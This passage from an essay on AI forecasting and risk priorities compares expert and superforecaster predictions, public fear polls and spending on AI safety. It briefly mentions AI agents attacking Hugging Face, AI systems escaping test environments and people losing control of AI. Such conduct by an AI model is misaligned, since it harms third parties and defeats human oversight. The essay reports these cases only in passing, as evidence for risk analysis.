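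To see how near this is, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported being four times as productive with Claude, a compound gain of 9% per point. At the threshold of 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. They consider even the fourfold figure too high, so the feedback was probably well below the threshold.

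The result depends heavily on the return to research. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs tripled over the same period, that would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, which the 9% would exceed. But research inputs may also be more than tripling, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

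In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose", and two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each extra point has probably also been rising, because early models didn't help researchers and recent ones do. "Not yet" is a fair summary of the estimate, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

Even an acceleration inside AI companies might not spread to most of the economy. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so it could become very good at making algorithms efficient without getting much better at running a hospital. The acceleration might also be short. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI companies also need places to put their chips, and local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American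 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How panels rank AI among technologies

Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, which allows AI to be compared with earlier technologies without relying on GDP. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture is at level 9, a "technology of the millennium". Level 10, a "technology of the epoch", is for changes like the rise of humans.

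LEAP's panelists first rated AI on this scale in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average probabilities they assigned to AI's impact by 2040.

| Level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | 24% | 23% |
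| 10, technology of the epoch | 11% | 8.5% |
| Level 8 or higher | 70% | 65.5% |

Nine months earlier, experts had given level 8 or higher a 63% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public gave it 43%. Among people who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

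The change is real but modest, since about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% moved up and 11% moved down. Superforecasters shifted more than experts did, which is notable because they had generally been more doubtful and don't work for AI companies. In the first three survey rounds, economists' forecasts of AI progress were also hard to distinguish from those of people in the industry. Acemoglu's caution is therefore not typical of the economists on the panel, though people who agree to forecast AI every month may take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

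American factories took about thirty years to get much out of electricity, yet the experts think AI will more likely than not have had an effect of that size by 2040. They may be underestimating the delay. They may also be thinking of AI's effects on politics, friendship and education, which could change faster than factories did.

A high level on the scale doesn't mean AI will be good for people. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

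### The industrial revolution as a test

The industrial revolution shows that a technology's contribution to economic growth at the time can be a poor measure of its long-run importance. British output per person grew by well under 1% a year in the revolution's early decades, and according to Crafts's growth accounting, steam contributed almost none of that. An economist in 1800 with perfect data would have ranked the steam engine as a minor technology. Yet industrialization ended humanity's dependence on muscle, wind and water, multiplied the population, began the warming of the climate and made mechanized war possible.

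Fast growth can also make a period look more important for humanity's long-run future than it was. Japan's economy grew by nearly 10% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, far faster than Britain's ever had, but mostly by adopting methods that other countries already used. The boom transformed the lives of Japanese people, but it changed humanity's direction much less than Britain's Industrial Revolution did, even though Britain's growth was slow at first.

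The formula for long-run importance explains the difference. If humanity has 10,000 equally valuable years ahead, as assumed earlier, a boom that made the world 20% better for 50 years would add 10 years of value. A change in political institutions that made the world 1% worse for all 10,000 years would lose 100. National accounts would record the boom in detail but might miss the political change entirely. They also don't show whether a change would have come anyway. If another country would have industrialized 50 years after Britain, Britain's lead mattered for those 50 years and for whatever lasting advantage it gave, such as an empire. It mattered much less for whether the world would ever have factories.

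Britain tried to keep its lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers took both abroad, as Erdil and Besiroglu recount, and the government gave up the bans by the 1840s. This fits Garfinkel's objection that people could do little to steer industrialization's long-run effects.

Economic size matters for the long run when it changes who holds power. If two countries began with equal economies and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would be about ten times as large after a decade. Britain never had such a large advantage over all its rivals, and Germany and the United States caught up within a century. A country with ten times its rivals' output might not give them time to catch up.

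## Whether past forecasts underestimated or overestimated computing

People who think AI matters most for the long run often also say that most people underestimate computing. Researchers can test this by checking past forecasts about computers whose target dates have passed. These forecasts cover capability (what systems can do), adoption (how much people use and pay for them) and social effect (what changes as a result, for example in jobs, elections or public opinion). The same forecaster can underestimate capability and overestimate social effect.

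### The 2022 tournament's first results

The XPT, the tournament in which superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and experts gave 3%, also included questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had given to the AI results that occurred.

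| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (school and university exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models drove all four results, so the results were likely to happen together. The forecast chance of all four could therefore have been as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. If the results had been unrelated, the figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts. Even the higher percentages count clearly against the superforecasters' forecasts, though less strongly against the experts'.

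But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

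The typical member of each group did no better than two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Combining participants' forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

The institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the various long-term dangers. The correlations were all close to zero, so these results don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better figure for AI. The test was weak because few of the 38 questions concerned AI and the groups hardly differed in accuracy. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

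### Forecasts that AI overtook

Before the tournament, forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, and the forecasters expected this to rise to 12.7%. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score was 50.3%, which the forecasters had not expected until about 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57.1% when the best score was about 68%.

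The timing exaggerated the miss on MATH, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, the forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% by then.

Progress was slower than predicted on one of the four benchmarks, which measured whether image-recognition systems could correctly identify pictures that someone had altered to fool them. Although this is only one benchmark, the result matters for safety because a system that gains abilities faster than resistance to such tricks may be more dangerous than one that improves evenly.

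Forecasts for the next year were better overall. *AI forecasting two years in* finds that Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 slightly overestimated MATH scores and slightly underestimated MMLU scores. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did at least as well, but the forecasters he had hired missed badly on MMLU again. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, because they had overlooked the July 2022 result that raised the record to 50%. Much of the underestimation therefore seems to come from outdated information, which forecasters can fix.

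Some recent panels have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. One reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though no single model had solved more than one.

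METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In a LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

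The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a related METR measure, the 50% horizon, doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. At that pace, an 80% horizon of three hours would reach eight in about five months. Both groups seem to have expected progress to slow sharply, which might still happen. Wrongly predicting a slowdown would be a different error from failing to notice the current rate.

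Even people who follow AI closely and expect fast progress can underestimate it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, five times the record then. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative".

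AI researchers as a group have also moved their forecasts earlier. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The median date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116 and then to 2098. It is too early to know whether the earlier dates were wrong, and different people answered each time. But repeated revisions in one direction suggest that AI kept progressing faster than researchers expected.

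### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

AI also has a long record of failed promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Funders lost patience in the 1970s, and again in the late 1980s after a boom in "expert systems", programs that applied rules written by specialists. These periods of low funding and interest are called AI winters. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider argued in 1960 that computers might amplify human thinking for only a while before they took over. *Licklider 1960* (Karpathy, 2023) notes that the work Licklider cited as evidence of rapid progress turned out to be a false start.

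Simon's failed forecast shows that experts can see real progress on narrow problems and still greatly underestimate what remains. Today's forecasters could make the same mistake wherever benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of a job. But his failure doesn't show that they are wrong, since they can measure systems that already do some of the work he had in mind.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst.

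Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the items. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in the book is evidence against this. It contains "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or chances of about 17 to 83%. This implies a chance above 83% for anything on the main list, so a success rate of 45% shows severe overconfidence. Muehlhauser adds that many items were vaguely worded, and that no one had asked other experts at the time for comparison.

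Forecasters were much less overconfident about computing. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes this to forecasters having a trend to follow, since the underlying technology was already getting cheaper and steadily more powerful in 1967.

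An 80% success rate doesn't rule out underestimation, because a list of predicted inventions leaves out whatever its makers failed to predict and doesn't show how far the correct predictions would go. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and too little only in electronics. In 1968 the electronics company RCA predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. The country had about 45 million by 1989, some 200 times as many. RCA was thinking of large, expensive machines that needed skilled operators, but cheap personal computers changed what "computer" meant.

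Stories about failed forecasts are easy to collect because people like to repeat predictions that now look foolish. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko agrees that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but treats computers and mobile phones as exceptions. This supports the claim that people have underestimated computing more than other technologies. It also means that a technology chosen at random will usually achieve less than its promoters expect.

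The best-known recent forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development from 2025 through 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that rate, developments expected to take a year would take about 18 months. The forecasters deliberately included more detail than they could be confident about. But one of them, Eli Lifland, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the comparison is a fair test of at least his views.

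Other ambitious forecasts have mixed records or will soon be tested. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that openly available models would fade. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. On Metaculus, the expected arrival of general AI moved later during 2025 and 2026, while researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had been moving their estimates earlier. People can be surprised by how well AI does on a test and still decide that the test measured less of what matters than they had thought.

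### Amara's law

Technologists often summarize this history with Amara's law, the saying that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Roy Amara headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his version to 1978, but Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* says that it isn't clear when Amara said it, and that colleagues remember him making the point in the 1960s or 1970s. He probably didn't originate the idea. In 1965 Licklider quoted a similar remark, which compared one year with "five or ten years", and already called it "a modern maxim". Bill Gates compared two years with ten in a 1996 book, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023).

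Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) argues that excited people overestimate a new technology's short-run effects because they forget the ordinary obstacles that delay it, and underestimate its long-run effects because they overlook how its consequences compound. The early disappointment over computers in offices fits this account well. But nobody has specified when the short run ends, so a defender of the law can explain almost any result by changing the cutoff.

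Forecasts with dates don't consistently follow the law. XPT participants underestimated AI progress over three years, which most people would call the short run. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead and overestimated progress in most fields. The law may still be useful advice for someone about to be disappointed by a product they're excited about, but it is poor evidence that AI's long-run effects will be larger than people now expect.

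### Adoption and social effect

A survey of 421 people at the end of 2024 allows a comparison of all three targets over the same year. Its organizers recruited respondents mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical. The table shows some of the results reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

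| Target | Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Capability | Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Capability | Computer-security competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Adoption | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
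| Social effect | Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were roughly right about most of the benchmarks but much too low on revenue, even though few people expected more from AI. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used old data for OpenAI. The true starting value was about $6.4 billion. The more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. Cotra also underestimated revenue, predicting only about $17 billion, though she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

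Revenue shows that customers pay for AI, but a company can buy a tool without getting much from it, and most executives in the 2026 survey described earlier had seen no effect on productivity. One year of revenue is also a short record, although one of the people who graded *AI 2027* later wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of even that scenario. Forecasters have more often overestimated adoption when they knew only that something was technically possible. Kay notes that the automated grocery and department stores the Hudson Institute had predicted were technically feasible by 1998, but customers didn't want them.

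There is less evidence about social effects, and it is mixed. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as remarkably accurate. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also overestimated how much people would misuse AI, predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear.

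In an opposite case, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But this is better evidence that forecasters underestimated what models could do than that they underestimated harm, because the rating reflects OpenAI's judgment of its models' capabilities, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from models of that year.

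### From faster progress to a higher risk of catastrophe

The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI is strongest for benchmark scores, especially among generalist forecasters and broad expert panels, and for AI companies' 2025 revenue. No one has shown that forecasters systematically underestimate AI's social effects, which would include a catastrophe. Underestimates of capability can still affect estimates of catastrophic risk, because they give people who doubted that dangerous AI would arrive soon a reason to doubt it less.

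Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how large the adjustment might be. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems. She thought most of the risk of losing control came from automated research rapidly improving AI. If nearly all of it did, her figures imply about a 5% chance of losing control once research was automated (0.5% ÷ 10%). If she found that she had underestimated progress, she might double the 10%, which would raise the risk of losing control to about 1%. Even if she became certain that research would be automated by the end of the year, the risk would rise only to about 5%, unless she also changed her mind about how likely automation was to lead to a loss of control.

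Benchmark scores are a poor guide to what happens next, which depends on whether developers can control their systems and how governments and rival companies respond. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is more relevant to the question of control than any mathematics score. Speed itself may also add to the risk, as LEAP's forecasters agreed. But defenders might gain from the same improvements in AI, so the direction of the adjustment is clearer than its size.

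*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because forecasters can't build a track record on AGI itself. Such tournaments would show who understands how fast AI capabilities are advancing. They could teach us more about danger if they also included questions about how often AI systems escape their test environments or how quickly companies repair known weaknesses. It is unclear whether skill at those questions carries over to forecasts for 2100, and the paper acknowledges that this is an open problem for long-range forecasting in general.

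## How much attention and money each danger receives

Experts on the LEAP panel attributed about 30% of the risk of global catastrophe to AI if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. If concern and spending matched those estimates, AI would rank near the top of most surveys and receive much of the money spent on prevention. AI has risen in recent surveys, though its rank depends heavily on the question asked, and spending on AI safety is still small.

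### What people fear

Chapman University surveys Americans every year about what frightens them. In 2026 it added questions about AI, and two AI fears entered the top ten. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the fear of AI harming the political process came third and the fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh, both above climate change. AI's effect on politics frightened 51.9% of respondents and its effect on the economy 49.7%, compared with 58.0% for American involvement in a world war and 48.2% for biological warfare, according to a Bengali report by Kishor Alo (2026).

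The ranks make these differences look larger than they are. Only 4.6 percentage points separate third place from tenth, and AI's effect on politics ranked above a serious illness in the family by 0.1 points. In a poll of 1,000 people, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so chance alone could reorder much of the list. AI also had more entries than most dangers, because Chapman asked separately about its effects on the environment, jobs and personal relationships.

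It would be a mistake to rank global dangers by these results. People can reasonably fear a relative's illness more than a biological war that would kill millions, and the two leading AI fears weren't about mass death. David Brancaccio, who reported the results for Marketplace, suggested treating them as a priority list for people who want to improve the world.

In polls about human extinction, AI usually ranks below nuclear war and climate change. In 2023 YouGov let Americans choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. About 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). In an older poll, YouGov asked about each cause separately, so people could express concern about all of them. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. AI came fifth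 of nine, just ahead of an act of God (42%).

The public looks much more worried when surveys ask for a probability. Rethink Priorities had earlier found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, five times the AI experts' estimate in the XPT. The most common answer, however, was about 1%. People can give AI a 15% chance and still leave it out of their top three if they give other dangers higher chances. Many may also have little idea what a 15% chance of extinction means. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, used a third method, asking Americans and Dutch people to name the most likely causes of extinction without a list. Their answers show which dangers come to mind when no list reminds them of ones they might have forgotten.

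The description of each danger matters too. RAND surveyed Americans about the six dangers in its assessment for the government, and the summary of *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* lists "harms from artificial intelligence" beside nuclear war, severe pandemics and severe changes to the climate. Harms from AI could include anything from an online scam to extinction, while a nuclear war can't be minor. It would be fairer to ask about an AI disaster and a nuclear war that each killed a tenth of humanity.

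International polls differ in similar ways. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) reported that 64% of people in 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious global challenge, while 26% said the same of AI. In June 2026 the research firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries (GZERO Media, 2026). The two AI figures can't be used to measure a change in concern, because GlobeScan asked how serious each problem was, while Public First asked people to choose the most important ones.

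### How leaders and risk professionals rank AI

The insurer AXA gives better evidence of change because it repeats the same kind of survey every year. Experts and members of the public rank emerging risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years, according to Claims Journal's *Climate, Geopolitical Conflict and Cyber Risks Top Concerns in Latest AXA Survey* (2024). In 2025 the experts ranked climate change first and "AI and Big Data" fourth (Atlas Magazine, 2025). In 2026 they ranked that category first, according to AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026). The public moved AI and big data from seventh to second, behind climate change.

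A year is a short time for such a large change, and the 2026 incidents may have contributed. But AXA's experts work in insurance, so they may think mainly of risks that would affect their customers within ten years. The category also includes big data, which covers privacy problems unrelated to extinction. In any ranking, one danger can rise only if another falls, so climate change could lose first place among the experts even if none of them worried less about it.

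The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveys more than 1,300 people from government, business, universities and other organizations. They rate the severity of each risk over two years and over ten. The table gives some of the ranks from the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*.

| Risk | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |
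| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Extreme weather | 4th | 1st |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26th | 2nd |
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions | 1st | 19th |
| War involving states | 5th | Outside the top ten |
| Infectious diseases | 27th | Outside the top ten |

The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low rank, 30th, among risks over the next two years. Respondents may see its dangers as distant, or they may have counted them under other risks, such as war and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, respondents are more concerned about AI than its rank suggests. Three of the ten leading risks over the next ten years come from computing in some form, which supports the broader claim about computers more than the claim about AI alone.

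Respondents also chose the single top risk for 2026, and AI came eighth, though it ranked 30th in the severity ratings for the next two years. Only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, chose AI. The rankings can differ this much because a small group of very worried people can raise a danger's rank when each respondent picks only one, while the severity ratings depend on everyone's answers.

The leaders' ten-year list has little in common with the forecasters' ranking of catastrophes. Neither war nor weapons of mass destruction made the overall top ten, although the XPT superforecasters considered nuclear war the most likely cause of mass death. The leaders may have been rating the damage they expected in an ordinary decade, and most decades pass without a nuclear war. They were also less pessimistic about technology as a whole than about other kinds of risk. 18% expected a calm or stable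 outlook for technology over ten years, so many apparently think AI could do serious damage without expecting technology in general to go badly.

### What the spending figures count

Even rough spending figures for the dangers measure very different things.

| Danger | Approximate yearly amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $1.9 trillion (2023) | Public and private investment in cutting emissions and adapting to warming |
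| Pandemics | $20 billion (2022 estimate) | Existing and expected spending on preparedness worldwide |
| Nuclear war | $2.5 billion (2024) | US government programmes against the spread of nuclear weapons and materials |
| AI catastrophe | $0.6 billion (rough calculation) | 3,000 people at $200,000 each |

The climate figure comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group. It includes spending on wind farms, railways and electric cars, which investors and drivers pay for partly for reasons unrelated to the climate. Only a small part of the spending is aimed at the extreme warming that could threaten civilization.

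The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the world needed about $31 billion a year for pandemic preparedness and was about $10 billion short. The remaining $20 billion or so includes money they expected governments to spend, and it pays for laboratories and disease monitoring that also help against ordinary outbreaks.

The nuclear figure leaves out other countries, diplomacy and the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also leaves out spending on the weapons themselves, which came to about $100 billion across the nuclear-armed states in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. People who believe that deterrence prevents war would count part of that spending as risk reduction, while those who see the weapons as the danger would count it as adding to the risk.

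In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. The count covered only organizations that describe their work as AI safety, and the charity thinks the true number working on the most important risks is a few thousand. At an assumed $200,000 a person for salary and overheads, 3,000 people would cost $600 million a year. Computing for experiments could add a lot to that.

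80,000 Hours compares these few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization (WHO). This comparison exaggerates how neglected AI is, because a fair one would include only the people working on the worst cases of each danger. Many WHO staff work on everyday health problems such as malaria, and few would count as working on pandemics that could end civilization.

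Spending on AI safety is also small compared with investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion in generative AI funding for 2023, about 42 times the $600 million calculated here for safety, and investment has grown a great deal since. But companies need their products to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so some of their product spending also pays for safety, and nobody has a precise way to separate the two.

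### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A large problem with little funding isn't automatically the best place for more money. To estimate the value of an extra dollar, effective altruists often multiply a problem's importance, its tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and its neglectedness:

value of solving 1% of the problem × percentage solved by a 1% increase in resources × percentage increase in resources from an extra dollar

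Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, and that each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of it. If the world spends $100 million a year on the problem, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase and does one unit of good. If the world spends $10 billion a year, the same $1 million is a 0.01% increase and does only a hundredth of a unit.

Dividing a danger's share of total risk by its share of spending combines importance and neglectedness. A ratio above 1 means that the danger's share of spending is smaller than its share of risk. By the table's figures, AI, nuclear war and pandemics together receive $23.1 billion, of which AI gets 2.6%. The superforecasters' estimates of a catastrophe from these three dangers add up to 7.93%, and AI's 2.13% is 27% of that total. AI's ratio is therefore about 10 (27 ÷ 2.6).

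| Risk estimate | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 31 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 29 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

AI has the highest ratio in every row, from about 2 to about 400 times that of nuclear war. A low enough estimate of AI risk would reverse the order. With the 0.0005% chance of extinction from AI by 2120 that Hadshar lists, and the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, nuclear war's ratio would be about 36 times AI's.

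The choice of spending figure can matter just as much. Foundations give only tens of millions of dollars a year to reducing nuclear danger. If we counted $50 million of grants instead of the US government's $2.5 billion, nuclear war would look more neglected than AI in both of the superforecasters' rows. That comparison would be unfair unless we also left company and government staff out of the AI figure. We therefore can't conclude from a ratio of 31 that AI deserves 31 times its present funding.

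### Whether more money would help

Tractability is the least known of the three terms, and the ratios don't include it. For an extra dollar to do as much good on nuclear risk as on AI, nuclear risk would have to be about twice as tractable using the superforecasters' catastrophe figures, or about 400 times as tractable using Ord's. 80,000 Hours is optimistic about AI because people have some influence over the result through how they choose to build and use it. That is a reason to think progress is possible, but it doesn't show how much another $100 million would reduce the risk. The charity also says that uncertainty about how fast AI will change the world makes it harder to compare AI with problems such as factory farming.

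Some safety research might make the problem worse. Safety researchers helped develop a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. This made chatbots better at refusing harmful requests, but also useful enough to attract many more customers and investors. If safety research makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, part of the $600 million should be counted as spending on AI development. Companies might have found the same method soon anyway, in which case the research would have done less harm but would also deserve less credit.

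Other problems have remedies that have been shown to work. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and doctors can measure within months whether a new vaccine protects people. No similar test can show whether an AI safety project, or much of the work on nuclear war, prevented a catastrophe. Someone who wants to be confident of saving lives therefore has a good reason to prefer work like vaccination. But effective remedies often attract funding already, so a donor's choice also depends on what an additional dollar would achieve.

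Another objection is that nobody needs to spend much on superintelligence in particular, because AI becomes dangerous only through familiar human failings, such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation, which societies already have reasons to correct. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting these failings would reduce many of the risks. But they doubt that people can correct them well enough, and they argue that researchers may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. If every mistake in AI research counts as a human failing, advice to correct such failings is too general to guide a budget.

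### Whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms

Many critics think the attention AI catastrophe receives is harmful. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged people to discuss actual risks. Showing that both AI catastrophe and present harms receive attention doesn't settle whether discussing one reduces attention to the other. Critics need evidence that present harms would receive more attention if people talked less about extinction.

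Swoboda and colleagues examine whether talk of existential risk affects investment and executives' influence, whether it helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and whether it leads politicians to do the same. They find little support for most of these claims. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, but they usually played down their products' risks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers.

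These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others warn of extinction, but not how much more politicians would have done without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data might help with present harms but do little against a system that seeks power, so a laboratory with one team has to choose which problem to work on. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

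Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All the participants then rated various effects of AI.

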